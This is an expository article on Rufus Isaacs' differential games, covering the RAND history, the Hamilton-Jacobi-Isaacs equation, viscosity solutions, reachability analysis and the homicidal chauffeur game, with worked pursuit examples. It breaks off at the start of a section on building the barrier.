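# Isaacs' Differential Games, Pursuit and Evasion, and Their Use in Multi-Agent Learning Benchmarks

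## How Isaacs turned pursuit into a game

A differential game is a contest in continuous time in which opposing players steer the same moving system. The system's motion follows differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes, and all the players influence those rates. The standard examples are chases, such as a missile pursuing an aircraft. Rufus Isaacs (1914–1981), an American engineer turned mathematician, founded and named the subject in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that then worked largely for the US Air Force. He wanted to know when a pursuer can force capture, whatever the evader does, and how long the capture takes.

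The mathematics of pursuit also applies to problems without a physical chase. Its uses include economics, sports, robotics and air combat, according to *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020). Pursuit has also become a common test task in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Isaacs and his successors have already answered some of the questions researchers study with these tests, especially who can win from a given starting position.

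### The missile question at RAND

Isaacs worked in industry before he came to the problem of pursuit. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics archive, he earned an engineering degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1936 and went to work for an air conditioning manufacturer. There he once wrote a differential equation about two feet long that included every detail of a problem, and was chagrined when he got no solution. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Columbia University, worked on aircraft propellers during the war and on guided missiles after it, and joined RAND in 1948.

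Most of the problems at RAND were military, and Isaacs recalled that game theory seemed indisputably the way to plan a war, because it analyses conflict and planning a war means analysing conflict. He and his colleagues discussed how a missile should steer toward an enemy aircraft. One proposal was a collision course, on which the missile heads for the point where the aircraft will be if it keeps straight on. Another was constant-bearing navigation, in which the missile steers so that the line from it to the aircraft keeps the same direction. For each scheme, the aircraft had some manoeuvre that could defeat it. Isaacs concluded that the question of the best pursuit "was unanswerable unless one also asked" for the best evasion.

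John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published their theory of games a few years earlier, and Isaacs took little from it beyond the notions of strategy and value. In the introduction to his 1965 book, excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, he complained that most writing on game theory consisted of general theorems and offered very little that anyone could use to get an answer.

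### One chase, worked through

A chase between two runners on a flat field without edges introduces the vocabulary. The pursuer runs at 10 metres per second and the evader at 8. Both can change direction instantly, and they start 21 metres apart. The pursuer catches the evader when the distance between them falls to 1 metre, which is called the capture radius.

The state is the set of numbers that describes the game at one moment. Here it is the evader's position relative to the pursuer, though for most purposes the distance between them is enough. A control is what a player chooses at that moment, in this case a direction to run in. A strategy is a rule that gives a control for every state, such as "run straight at the evader" or "run directly away from the pursuer". The payoff is the number the players compete over, in this game the time until capture, which the pursuer tries to minimize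 and the evader tries to maximize. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss.

If the pursuer always runs straight at the evader, the distance between them shrinks by at least 2 metres per second, because the pursuer runs at 10 metres per second and the evader at 8. The pursuer has 20 metres to close, so capture takes at most 10 seconds, whatever the evader does. If the evader always runs directly away, the distance shrinks by at most 2 metres per second, so capture takes at least 10 seconds, whatever the pursuer does. These bounds are equal, so the value of the game from this starting state is 10 seconds. The two strategies form an equilibrium, or saddle point, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If the evader ran sideways, for instance, the distance would at first shrink by 10 metres per second instead of 2. For a starting distance d, a capture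 radius l, a pursuer's speed w and a speed ratio μ (the evader's speed divided by the pursuer's), the same reasoning gives a value of (d − l) / (w(1 − μ)).

Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, writes the general case as dx/dt = f(t, x, u, v), where t is time, x the state, u the pursuer's control and v the evader's. Both players know the current state exactly, but usually not the opponent's current control. The payoff has two parts, an amount that accumulates during play and an amount that depends on where play ends. When the payoff is just the duration of play, the first part grows by one unit per second and the second is zero. The game has a value when the lowest payoff that the pursuer can guarantee against every evader strategy equals the highest payoff that the evader can guarantee against every pursuer strategy.

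A strategy has to be a rule rather than a route, because a pursuer who worked out a meeting point at the start and ran there blindly would miss any evader who turned. The missile schemes had this flaw. Weintraub and colleagues point out that once one player commits to a known rule, the opponent faces an ordinary optimisation problem, of the kind engineers call optimal control. Isaacs thought that readers of his book kept missing this. In a 1969 paper he argued that much of classical mathematics consists of one-player games, and that differential games lie a level above it because each player must account for an opponent who is doing the same.

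### Whether, and how soon

Isaacs distinguished games of kind, where the only question is whether capture happens, from games of degree, where the outcome is a quantity, such as how long capture takes.

In the game of kind for the two runners, whether the pursuer can force capture depends only on the speed ratio. A slower evader loses from every start. An evader at least as fast as the pursuer can avoid capture from any start outside the capture radius by running directly away, since the distance then never shrinks. The formula for the value grows without limit as μ approaches 1.

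Most pursuit games are more complicated. If the pursuer drives a car that cannot turn sharply, or the field has walls, the outcome may depend on where the players start. Bernhard calls a state capturable if the pursuer has a strategy that ends the game in finite time against any defence, and safe if the evader has a strategy that guarantees escape. The surface between the two sets is called the barrier. Mathematicians had to prove that every state is either capturable or safe, and by Bernhard's account they have done so for essentially all the pursuit games of interest.

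The game of degree is played inside the capturable set, because time to capture is undefined where there is no capture. Bernhard assigns endless play an infinite payoff, so the pursuer prefers any capture, however late, to none. Another approach is to ask how close the pursuer can get, rather than whether it can capture the evader. If both runners move at 10 metres per second, the pursuer cannot force the distance below the original 21 metres. The smallest distance the pursuer can force determines whether capture is possible for any given capture radius.

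### From "Games of Pursuit" to the book

Isaacs first set out these ideas in "Games of Pursuit", a RAND paper that *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) dates to November 1951. Its examples included a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large parking lot, and a police car chasing a fugitive through a grid of streets under traffic rules that forbid left turns. Colleagues who followed the work in RAND's seminars were enthusiastic at first, but their enthusiasm dwindled, and a proposed joint research project did not go ahead. Isaacs recalled hearing "Too hard", "Not rigorous" or "No existence theorem" from fellow mathematicians. A mathematical journal rejected the paper. He later called the rejection understandable because, although the paper contained his main principle, its handling of continuous games was "crude and a bit erroneous", and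 no brief article could have conveyed so unfamiliar a theory.

Isaacs wanted RAND to put substantial resources into a joint effort or, failing that, to support a long investigation by him alone. RAND did neither, and he left in the winter of 1954–55. Around that time he summarised his results in four research memoranda, all titled *Differential Games*. *Differential Games I* introduced the concepts through pursuit, battle and aiming games, and *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) took up the mathematical definition. The memoranda did not circulate widely. Pesch and Plail (2012), in *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*, report that readers considered them cryptic, and contrast them with a RAND memorandum by Magnus Hestenes on the quickest flight paths for aircraft, which contained instructions for engineers and circulated more widely.

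Isaacs moved to Lockheed, Hughes Aircraft and then two defence research institutes. At Hughes, after a series of accidents that made headlines, he studied how aircraft and ships can avoid collisions. The same mathematics applied, except that the two players cooperate and both maximise, whereas in a chase one maximises and the other minimises. He finished the manuscript of *Differential Games* in March 1963, and Wiley published it in 1965, with revised versions of the four memoranda as its first four chapters. The book won the Lanchester Prize of the Operations Research Society of America. Bernhard writes that the work of the early 1950s had been largely ignored until the book came out.

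The complaint about rigour had merit. The best strategy in a pursuit game often requires a player to switch abruptly from one control to another as the state crosses some line. These jumps can leave the differential equation with no solution or more than one, and then a pair of strategies no longer determines what happens. Until someone decides which strategies to allow, "the lowest payoff that the pursuer can guarantee" has no exact meaning. Isaacs made a partial attempt at this and left the rest to others. In his preface he granted that a book without existence and uniqueness theorems might look like heresy. He replied that concentrating on particular problems had brought the new phenomena to light, and that theorems general enough to cover them all would be unmanageably long. Reviewers mostly accepted this defence. Lamberto Cesari warned readers not to expect an analysis of existence but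 praised the variety of the solutions. Hans Witsenhausen thought that the rigorous justification might take a long time and that this only made the book more valuable. Wendell Fleming, a RAND colleague who did much to supply the missing proofs, later compared Isaacs to Laplace, another applied mathematician whose correct ideas were proved only afterwards.

The warning "too hard" was also fair. Sixty years after the RAND seminars, Bernhard wrote that no practical method of solution works beyond three or four state dimensions, except for games with linear equations and quadratic payoffs.

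### The tenet of transition

Isaacs called the main principle of his 1951 paper the tenet of transition. When play moves to a new state, the rest of the game is itself a game that starts from that state, and good players play it optimally too. So the value at the present state equals the payoff that accumulates during a short step plus the value at the state where the step ends, provided that the pursuer chooses its control for that step to minimize this sum and the evader chooses its control to maximize it.

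In the example of the two runners, one second of good play on both sides shrinks the gap from 21 metres to 19. The value at 19 metres is 9 seconds, and adding the second already played gives the original 10. If the pursuer stood still for that second while the evader fled, the gap would grow to 29 metres and the total time would be 15 seconds. If the evader stood still while the pursuer closed in, the gap would shrink to 11 metres and the total would be 6 seconds. As the time step shrinks to zero, the tenet becomes a partial differential equation for the value, Isaacs' main equation.

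Bernhard treats the tenet as the same idea as Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state it led to. Bellman, who was also at RAND, had used the principle as the basis for dynamic programming, his method for problems in which decisions come in stages. In its basic form, the method has a single decision-maker, who looks for a maximum or a minimum. Isaacs needed to handle two players, one maximising and the other minimising, with each player's best choice depending on the other's. John Bather, reviewing the book in 1966, found it surprising that Isaacs had not recognised the similarity to Bellman's principle.

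At RAND, Isaacs and Bellman knew that their methods overlapped, and they were touchy about it. Fleming remembered a seminar at which Bellman solved some problems by dynamic programming and Isaacs remarked, correctly, that his own methods would solve them too. Bellman disagreed, and after each had repeated himself a few times, Isaacs quoted (more or less) the line "If the Bellman says it three times, it must be true" from Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*.

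Breitner (2005), in *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions*, sides with Isaacs on precedence, claiming that "Games of Pursuit" already held "rudimentary precursors" of dynamic programming, backward analysis (solving a game from its end toward its beginning) and the maximum principle (a condition that an optimal control must satisfy at each moment). Isaacs' priority in dynamic programming is hard to establish. Stuart Dreyfus, drawing on Bellman's autobiography, dates Bellman's interest in multistage decisions to the summer of 1949, two years before Isaacs' paper, while Isaacs recalled that Bellman's principle reached the RAND seminars a little after his own. It seems more likely that the two colleagues developed similar ideas while working side by side on related problems. Isaacs came to a similar view, writing of "parallel evolution when the time was ripe".

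Pesch and Plail go further than Breitner and call Isaacs' tenet a "minimaximum principle", even more general than the maximum principle, though they also find an early formulation of the maximum principle in Hestenes' memorandum of 1950. Bernhard's account suggests some caution about this comparison, because the maximum principle can test one path at a time. In a game between players who react to the state, the rate at which the value changes with the state can jump partway along an optimal path, and locating those jumps requires constructing the whole family of optimal paths around it. Isaacs had come to think the tenet "a mere truism" and mentioned it in the book only by title, which he regretted once he saw how widely people cited Bellman and the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin.

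The operations research society INFORMS lists Lloyd Shapley among Isaacs' colleagues at RAND. In "Stochastic Games" (1953), Shapley applied the same recursive idea to games played in discrete steps. At each step, both players choose an action at the same time, and the two actions together determine an immediate payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The value of a state is the value of a one-step game whose payoffs are the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the next state. Shapley assumed finitely many states and actions and a positive chance at every step that play stops, which let him prove that the value exists and is unique. Isaacs' critics faulted his work for lacking such a proof. Players in Shapley's games may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. They don't need to in a chase where each player controls only their own motion and sees the full state, because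 the order in which they choose at a given instant makes no difference. Researchers in multi-agent learning call Shapley's model a Markov game and use it widely, so most learned pursuit takes place in discrete steps, while most of the exact capture conditions come from Isaacs' continuous setting.

### Pursuit games in the Soviet Union

Soviet mathematicians came to pursuit games separately, also through a problem about aircraft. Gamkrelidze (2003), in *Discovery of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control*, recalls that two Air Force colonels visited Pontryagin at the Steklov Institute in Moscow in early spring 1955 with a problem about optimal aircraft manoeuvres involving five differential equations and three controls, two of them bounded. Pontryagin, until then a leading topologist, took the first step toward a general answer in three sleepless nights, and this work led to the maximum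 principle. His student D. L. Kelendzheridze extended this one-player theory to a pursuer and an evader in a 1961 dissertation, though Bernhard notes that the resulting chapter in the Pontryagin group's book lacked strategies that respond to the current state. Isaacs first saw that book in March 1963, a few days after finishing his own. Pontryagin published *On the theory of differential games* in 1966 and developed geometric methods for games with linear equations. Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin worked instead with "stable bridges", sets of positions within which a player can hold the state until it reaches the target, which Bernhard considers close to Isaacs' barriers. They also broadened the definition of a solution to a differential equation to allow strategies with jumps, and proved that a value exists. Leon Petrosyan wrote his 1965 thesis on a class of pursuit games and solved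 several with simple motion, including one with two pursuers and one evader and the "lifeline" game, in which the evader tries to reach a line before capture.

Isaacs and Pontryagin were both invited to speak at the first international conference on differential games, held in Amherst, Massachusetts, in 1969, but Pontryagin could not attend. The following year he spoke on the subject at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice, using a much simplified model of aircraft in pursuit. Afterwards Alexander Grothendieck asked whether he felt morally responsible for supporting military trends. Pontryagin replied that by the same logic nobody could speak openly about parts of abstract algebra, since cryptography depends on the theory of finite fields and has far closer ties to the military.

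## The equation that defines the value of the game

Isaacs' main equation is the limit of the tenet of transition as the time step shrinks to zero, and it holds wherever the value varies smoothly. Most writers now call it the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, because it extends an equation that William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi developed for mechanics in the nineteenth century. A solution gives the time to capture from each starting state, and its slope determines which control each player should use.

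### From a short step to an equation

Take a chase in which the payoff is the time to capture and the laws of motion stay the same throughout. As before, x is the state, u and v are the pursuer's and the evader's controls, and f(x, u, v) is the velocity of the state. V(x) is the value. During a step of length h, the state moves to about x + h f(x, u, v) and h units of time pass. By the tenet of transition,

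V(x) ≈ min over u, max over v of [h + V(x + h f(x, u, v))].

The gradient ∇V is the list of rates at which V changes as each number in the state changes. The dot product ∇V · f multiplies each of these rates by the matching velocity and adds the results, which gives the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. For small h, the value at the new state is therefore about V(x) + h ∇V · f(x, u, v). Put this into the tenet, subtract V(x) from both sides, divide by h and let h go to zero. The result is

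min over u, max over v of [∇V(x) · f(x, u, v)] + 1 = 0.

The 1 is the passage of time. When both players play well, the time left until capture falls by one second per second.

The equation determines only how V changes from state to state, so it also needs the boundary condition V = 0 where capture occurs. This condition applies on the usable part of the capture boundary, where the pursuer can force the state inward whatever the evader does. Bernhard defines this part as the boundary states where min over u, max over v of [n · f(x, u, v)] is negative, with n a vector pointing straight out of the capture set. Some of the boundary may fail this test. For example, a pedestrian standing beside a car door can step away because the car cannot move sideways.

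For other payoffs, and for games that change with time, the equation becomes ∂V/∂t + min over u, max over v of [L + ∇V · f] = 0. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which the value at a fixed state changes with time, and L is the rate at which the payoff accumulates. The expression in brackets is the Hamiltonian. In the time-to-capture game, L is 1 and ∂V/∂t is zero.

### A chase along a line

Two players run along a straight line, with the evader ahead by a gap x. The pursuer can run at any speed up to 1 in either direction, and the evader at any speed up to μ, which is less than 1. If u and v are their velocities, counted as positive in the direction from pursuer to evader, the gap changes at the rate v − u. The state is a single number, so the gradient is just the slope V′(x), and the equation is

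min over u, max over v of [V′(x)(v − u)] + 1 = 0.

A wider gap takes longer to close, so V′ is positive. The pursuer then makes the bracket smallest with u = 1, and the evader makes it largest with v = μ. Both run forward at full speed. This leaves −V′(x)(1 − μ) + 1 = 0, so the slope is 1/(1 − μ) everywhere. The value is zero at the capture radius l, which gives

V(x) = (x − l)/(1 − μ).

The runners at 10 and 8 metres per second fit this formula if the unit of time is a tenth of a second, in which the pursuer covers 1 metre and the evader 0.8. With a gap of 21 metres and a capture radius of 1 metre, V is 20/0.2 = 100 tenths, or 10 seconds, as before. The slope is 5, so each extra metre of gap adds 5 tenths of a second to the time to capture. Substituting these values into the equation gives 5 × (0.8 − 1) + 1 = 0.

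The left side also measures how much a mistake changes the total time to capture. If the evader stands still while the pursuer runs, the left side becomes 5 × (0 − 1) + 1 = −4, so capture comes 0.4 seconds sooner for each 0.1 seconds the evader stands still. If the pursuer stands still while the evader runs, it becomes 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5, so capture comes 0.5 seconds later for each 0.1 seconds the pursuer stands still.

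Isaacs used what he called the verification theorem to show that a smooth solution V of the equation is the true value of the game. A pursuer who always uses the minimising control makes V fall by at least 1 per unit of time against any evader. V reaches zero only at capture, so capture comes no later than time V(x). An evader who always uses the maximising control keeps V from falling faster than 1 per unit of time, so capture comes no sooner. At RAND, Berkovitz and Fleming used the calculus of variations in *On Differential Games with Integral Payoff* (1955) to derive conditions that a saddle point must satisfy in one type of game. They then strengthened these into conditions that guarantee a saddle point and gave a method for constructing it.

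The verification argument assumes that V is differentiable at every state. It also assumes that taking the minimum and the maximum in either order gives the same value, because the pursuer's guarantee uses one order and the evader's uses the other.

### When the order of choice matters

In "min over u, max over v", the evader chooses v with knowledge of u. Reversing the order gives that advantage to the pursuer. Isaacs' condition is that both orders give the same number at every state and for every possible gradient, written p:

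min over u, max over v of [L + p · f] = max over v, min over u of [L + p · f].

The chase along a line meets the condition. Its bracket, p(v − u), is the sum of pv, which depends only on the evader's control, and −pu, which depends only on the pursuer's. Neither player gains by knowing the other's choice, so minimizing and maximizing in either order gives −|p|(1 − μ). Bernhard points out that any pursuit game splits in this way if each player's control affects only that player's own motion and the payoff is the time to capture.

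The condition fails when the two controls multiply. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández, in *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games*, give an example with a single number x that changes at the rate uz. The minimiser chooses u and the maximiser z, and each can choose only −1 or +1. With L = 0, the bracket is puz. A maximiser who sees u can always match signs to obtain |p|, while a minimiser who sees z can always obtain −|p|. (The paper prints the first of these as 0, apparently a slip, since its own definition gives |p|.)

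Suppose the payoff in this game is the final position of x and ten seconds remain. Then x rises by 10 if the maximiser sees each choice of u before replying, and falls by 10 if the minimiser instead sees each of the maximiser's choices first. The payoff in the first case is the upper value of the game, and in the second case the lower value. Because they differ, this game has no value in the ordinary sense.

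Randomising closes the gap between the lower and upper values. If both players toss a fair coin many times a second to choose their signs, the pushes up and down nearly cancel and x hardly moves. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández divide play into short intervals in which both players choose at random and neither sees the other's current choice. As the intervals shrink, the values of these step-by-step games approach a single limit between the lower and upper values, a result they credit first to Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix. In this example, the limit is the starting position of x.

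### Working backward from capture

Isaacs solved his equation from the end of the game toward its beginning. At a point on the usable part, V is zero, and it is also zero at neighbouring points along the boundary. The gradient there must therefore point straight out of the capture set, and the equation fixes its length. With the gradient known, the minimum and maximum in the equation give both players' best controls, and these give the velocity of the state. The solver takes a short step backward along this path, updates the gradient and repeats. Bernhard writes the pair of equations for this procedure as

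dx/dt = f(x, û, v̂) and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x,

where û and v̂ are the best controls, p is the gradient of V carried along the path, and H is the Hamiltonian. The second equation describes how the gradient changes from one point of the path to the next. A path from each point of the usable part produces a family that spreads through the state space, and the value at any state on a path is the time that the path takes to reach capture.

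The chase along a line has only one path. It starts at a gap of 1 metre with a slope of 5, and the slope stays constant because f does not depend on x. Going backward in time, the gap grows by 0.2 metres every tenth of a second and reaches 21 metres after 100 tenths.

Joining the ends of the line into a circular track creates a state where the value has no single slope, so the equation has no meaning there. Suppose the track is 42 metres long and x is the clockwise distance from the pursuer to the evader. The pursuer can now capture from either side, at x = 1 or x = 41. One backward path starts from each end, and after 100 tenths they meet at x = 21, where the players are on opposite sides of the track. If the solver extends the paths further, they overlap and give two times for the same state. At x = 31, for instance, one path gives 150 tenths and the other 50. The pursuer would take the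 shorter way round, so 50 is correct. The value therefore rises with a slope of 5 to a peak of 100 at x = 21, then falls with a slope of −5.

The evader also has no clear best move at the peak, because it should run away from the side the pursuer comes from, and the pursuer has not yet chosen a side. Bernhard (1977), in *Singular surfaces in differential games*, found that in some games one player must react to the other's current control, even when each player controls only their own motion.

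On the track, comparing two times is enough to repair the solution. Other kinks lie across the optimal paths, so play passes through them and continues. A solver cannot find these jumps in slope by following one path at a time. Isaacs, John Breakwell and Antony Merz identified several kinds of surface where they occur, but a general construction for one kind, the focal surface, did not appear until 2005.

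The value itself can also jump, and Bernhard notes that it usually does so across barriers inside the region of capture. A car that just misses a pedestrian must turn round and try again, so two almost identical starting positions can have very different capture times. The derivation of the equation assumed that a small move changes V only slightly, which is false at these jumps.

The backward method is reliable near the capture boundary, before paths, called characteristics, begin to cross. In *Viscosity solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, Crandall and Lions (1983) write that the classical method gives only local results because characteristics cross.

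### How mathematicians answered "not rigorous"

Isaacs heard the objection at RAND that strategies with abrupt switches could leave the outcome of play undefined, and that the value often lacked the derivatives his equation required. Work on the first problem matured in the early 1970s, and researchers found an answer to the second a decade later.

Elliott and Kalton (1972), in *Values in differential games*, worked with strategies that respond to the opponent's controls instead of to the state. Bernhard credits Emilio Roxin and Pravin Varaiya with the same idea. One player chooses a control signal, which is a complete schedule of controls over time. The other has a rule that turns any such signal into a response signal. The only restriction is that the rule must be non-anticipative, meaning that it cannot depend on the opponent's future controls. If two opposing signals agree up to some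 moment, the responses to them must also agree up to that moment. Once the first player has picked a signal, both signals are functions of time. Under standard conditions the differential equation then has exactly one solution, so the payoff is well defined even if the controls jump.

This gives exact definitions of the two values. For the upper value, the evader has the reactive rule and the pursuer picks a signal; the roles are reversed for the lower value. The definition can be confusing because the reacting player chooses the rule first, without knowing which signal the opponent will pick, yet acts second at each instant of play, as Lee and Tomlin (2021) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Equations for Two Classes of State-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*.

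Rules that respond to the state are easier to use in practice, and Bernhard cites a lemma by Leonard Berkovitz for evaluating them. If the outcome of play is well defined under a pursuer's rule, the longest capture time that any evader strategy can achieve against that rule equals the longest that any pre-planned control schedule can achieve. We can therefore find what the rule guarantees by searching only over the evader's control schedules, which is a one-player problem.

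Lions and Souganidis (1984) describe the second difficulty in *Differential Games, Optimal Control and Directional Derivatives of Viscosity Solutions*. The value V satisfies Isaacs' equation if it is regular, but it is usually not smooth enough for the equation to make sense. Crandall and Lions had just proposed a remedy called a viscosity solution, which replaces the derivatives of V with those of smooth functions that touch it.

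The idea follows from the tenet of transition. Suppose that a smooth function φ equals V at the state x and lies on or above it nearby. By the tenet, V(x) is the min-max of h + V(next state), and this cannot exceed the min-max of h + φ(next state). Subtract φ(x), which equals V(x), divide by h and let h shrink. What remains is an inequality that contains no slope of V:

min over u, max over v of [∇φ(x) · f(x, u, v)] + 1 ≥ 0.

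If φ touches V from below, the same steps give the reverse inequality, ≤ 0. A continuous function is a viscosity solution if every smooth function that touches it, at any state, satisfies the corresponding inequality. Where V is smooth, the touching functions have the same slope as V, so the two inequalities combine into Isaacs' equation.

On the circular track, the tests accept the true value and reject false solutions. For a touching function with slope s, the left side of the inequality is 1 − 0.2|s|. Smooth functions can touch the peak at x = 21 from above with any slope from −5 to 5, and these slopes all make the left side at least zero, as required. No smooth function can touch the peak from below, so the peak passes. A false solution is the zigzag that rises from 0 at x = 1 to 50 at x = 11, falls back to 0 at x = 21, and repeats the pattern up to x = 41. It has the correct slope of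 5 or −5 everywhere except at its corners, and it is zero at both places of capture, but it would mean immediate capture when the players are on opposite sides of the track. The zigzag fails the test at x = 21, where a horizontal line touches its valley from below and the left side is 1 when it should be at most 0.

Reversing the inequalities would allow valley-shaped corners in the solution instead of peaks. The name "viscosity solution" comes from an older technique that adds a small second-derivative term to the equation and then shrinks it to zero. The term acts like friction in a fluid and rounds off the corners. Fleming had used this technique on differential games in 1964.

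*Some Properties of Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Crandall, Evans and Lions, 1984) emphasizes that a viscosity solution need not be differentiable anywhere, so crossing paths do not rule one out. It also reports very general theorems on existence and uniqueness. Several people linked these solutions to games at about the same time. Lions and Souganidis credit Panagiotis Souganidis with the proof for the values defined by Fleming and by Avner Friedman, and Lawrence Evans and Souganidis with the proof for the Elliott-Kalton values.

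The upper value is the only viscosity solution of the equation with "min over u, max over v", and the lower value is the only viscosity solution of the equation with the order reversed. If Isaacs' condition holds, the two equations are the same, so the upper and lower values are equal and the game has a value. The same reasoning showed that the competing definitions of the value that had accumulated since the 1960s all give the same number. Lions and Souganidis also proved that the viscosity tests are equivalent to a condition on the sign of certain generalised slopes of the value, which Subbotin had found in the Soviet Union.

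Bernhard states the main theorem for games that are certain to end and in which every path crosses the terminal boundary at an angle. The solution it identifies is bounded and continuous, so a pursuit game whose capture time is discontinuous, or infinite from some starting points, needs further theory. Bernhard mentions work by Pierre Cardaliaguet, Marc Quincampoix and Patrick Saint-Pierre that requires less regularity.

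Even when a solution is known to exist, solvers must still compute it. An accurate value may not yield a good strategy, because the players' choices depend on the value's slope. Suppose the computed value for the chase along a line contains an error of 0.01 sin(1000x). The error never exceeds a hundredth of a time unit, but it adds between −10 and 10 to the true slope of 5. Wherever the total is negative, a pursuer following the formula runs away from the evader. Bernhard therefore asks for numerical methods whose slopes converge as well as their values.

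Bounds on the value are easier to obtain than the value itself. Elliott and Kalton's *Cauchy problems for certain Isaacs-Bellman equations and games of survival* showed that functions satisfying the equation only as an inequality give upper or lower bounds. For the runners on a line, the function 6(x − 1) is too steep, and the left side of the equation is 6 × (0.8 − 1) + 1 = −0.2 instead of zero. Because the result is negative, the function falls by at least 1 per unit of time when the pursuer runs forward. The pursuer can therefore guarantee capture from a gap of 21 metres within 120 tenths of a second, compared with the true value of 100.

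### Reading the winner from the sign of the value

The equation can also settle Isaacs' game of kind, where the question is whether capture or collision occurs. Engineers routinely use this approach, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, to certify that a vehicle will avoid a collision. They replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity, such as the smallest distance between the players before a deadline, then solve for its value and use the sign to decide who wins. Level set theorems justify using the sign this way, but Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that some published versions were wrong about states where the value is exactly zero.

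In a chase with a deadline T, let the payoff be the smallest distance reached before the deadline, minus the capture radius. The evader now maximises the payoff and the pursuer minimises it, and the pursuer is the player who reacts. By the corrected theorem, the evader can escape until the deadline if the value is greater than zero, and the pursuer can force capture if it is zero or less. For the runners on a line, the value is x − l − (1 − μ)T as long as this expression is not negative. With a starting gap of 21 metres and a deadline of 50 tenths of a second, the value is 10 metres, so the evader is safe until the deadline. With a deadline of 100 tenths, the value is zero, and the pursuer captures the evader at the deadline.

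The theorem assumes standard smoothness and growth conditions, along with two others that authors often overlook. First, for each state and each choice by the other player, the velocities available to the reacting player must form a convex set, meaning any velocity between two available ones is also available. Second, the set of trajectories on which the reacting player wins must be closed, meaning it includes its limits. In the chase, a distance of exactly l must therefore count as capture.

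Hirsch and colleagues show what goes wrong without convexity in a game where a number starts at zero and changes at the rate a + b. The opponent chooses a between −1 and 1. The reacting player chooses b and wins if the number is exactly zero at the deadline. If b has the same range as a, the reacting player sets b = −a and the number never moves. If b can only be −1 or 1, rapid switching still keeps the number as close to zero as the reacting player likes, so the value of the game is zero. But the opponent now wins by holding a = 0 until the number leaves zero, which must happen because b is never zero, and then pushing it away from zero at full strength. The reacting player can keep the number from moving further but can't bring it back to zero.

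The other counterexample concerns closed targets. Both players can choose any rate between −1 and 1, and this time the player who does not react wants the number to be exactly zero at the deadline. The reacting player watches the opponent's push for an instant, then pushes at full strength in the same direction until the end. The opponent can cancel this push but cannot undo the tiny initial drift, so it can finish as close to zero as it likes but not exactly at zero. The value is zero again, and the reacting player wins.

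If the conditions hold, a tie therefore goes to the player who reacts. If the pursuer is not that player, capture should mean a distance strictly less than l, and the pursuer needs a value strictly on its own side of zero. Hirsch and colleagues trace the missing convexity condition to a standard 2005 paper by Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin, and the closed-target error to a 2015 paper by Jaime Fisac, Tomlin and others. Tomlin and Fisac also co-wrote the correction. They don't think the errors should immediately concern practitioners, and a value strictly above or below zero identifies the winner even without the two extra conditions.

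The corrected theorem applies to games with a fixed deadline. For capture at any time, one can move the deadline later and check the sign of the value. With a slower evader on a line, the value first reaches zero at T = (x − l)/(1 − μ), which is the capture time given by Isaacs' equation.

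## The homicidal chauffeur and the condition for capture

In the homicidal chauffeur game, which Isaacs introduced in "Games of Pursuit", a car chases a slower pedestrian on an open field. The car drives forward at constant speed and has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. The car wins if it comes within a set distance of the pedestrian, called the capture radius. A slower runner cannot escape a faster one on an open field, but the pedestrian can escape the car if the car needs enough room to turn. Whether the car can force a capture depends on the ratio of the pedestrian's speed to the car's speed and the ratio of the capture radius to the turning radius.

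### The chase from the driver's seat

To work with these ratios alone, we can use the car's turning radius as the unit of distance and the time the car takes to drive that distance as the unit of time. The car's speed and turning radius are then both 1, the pedestrian's speed is μ, and the capture radius is l. In the examples below, the car has a turning radius of 10 metres and drives at 10 metres per second, so one unit of distance is 10 metres and one unit of time is one second.

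On a map, the state consists of five numbers: two for the car's position, one for its heading and two for the pedestrian's position. Isaacs reduced them to two by putting the car at the origin with the y-axis pointing straight ahead. The pedestrian is then x units to the car's right and y units in front of it. The equations of motion are

x′ = −yu + μ sin ψ

y′ = xu − 1 + μ cos ψ.

The driver chooses the turn rate u, from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The pedestrian chooses the direction ψ, an angle clockwise from the car's heading. The −1 in the second equation comes from the car's forward motion, which shifts the pedestrian backward relative to the car. The terms with u come from the car's rotation. When the car turns right, a pedestrian straight ahead swings to its left. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*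 that two numbers are enough because the pedestrian can turn on the spot, so their current heading doesn't affect what they can do next.

### Where the car can make contact

Take a pedestrian exactly at the capture radius, at an angle φ from dead ahead, so that x = l sin φ and y = l cos φ. The equations give the rate at which the distance changes:

r′ = μ cos(ψ − φ) − cos φ.

The turn rate u has dropped out because rotating the car does not change its distance from the pedestrian. The pedestrian's best move is to run straight away from the car, with ψ = φ, which makes the rate μ − cos φ. The usable part of the capture circle, where this rate is negative, is the front arc where φ is less than arccos μ on either side. This arc extends 60 degrees to each side of dead ahead for a pedestrian at half the car's speed, but only about 37 degrees for one at 0.8 of the car's speed.

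At the two ends of the arc the rate is zero, and the pedestrian grazes the capture circle. The states that lead to a graze form the barrier. *Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2023) notes that Merz did not count a graze as capture, since he required the distance to fall below the capture radius.

### Building the barrier

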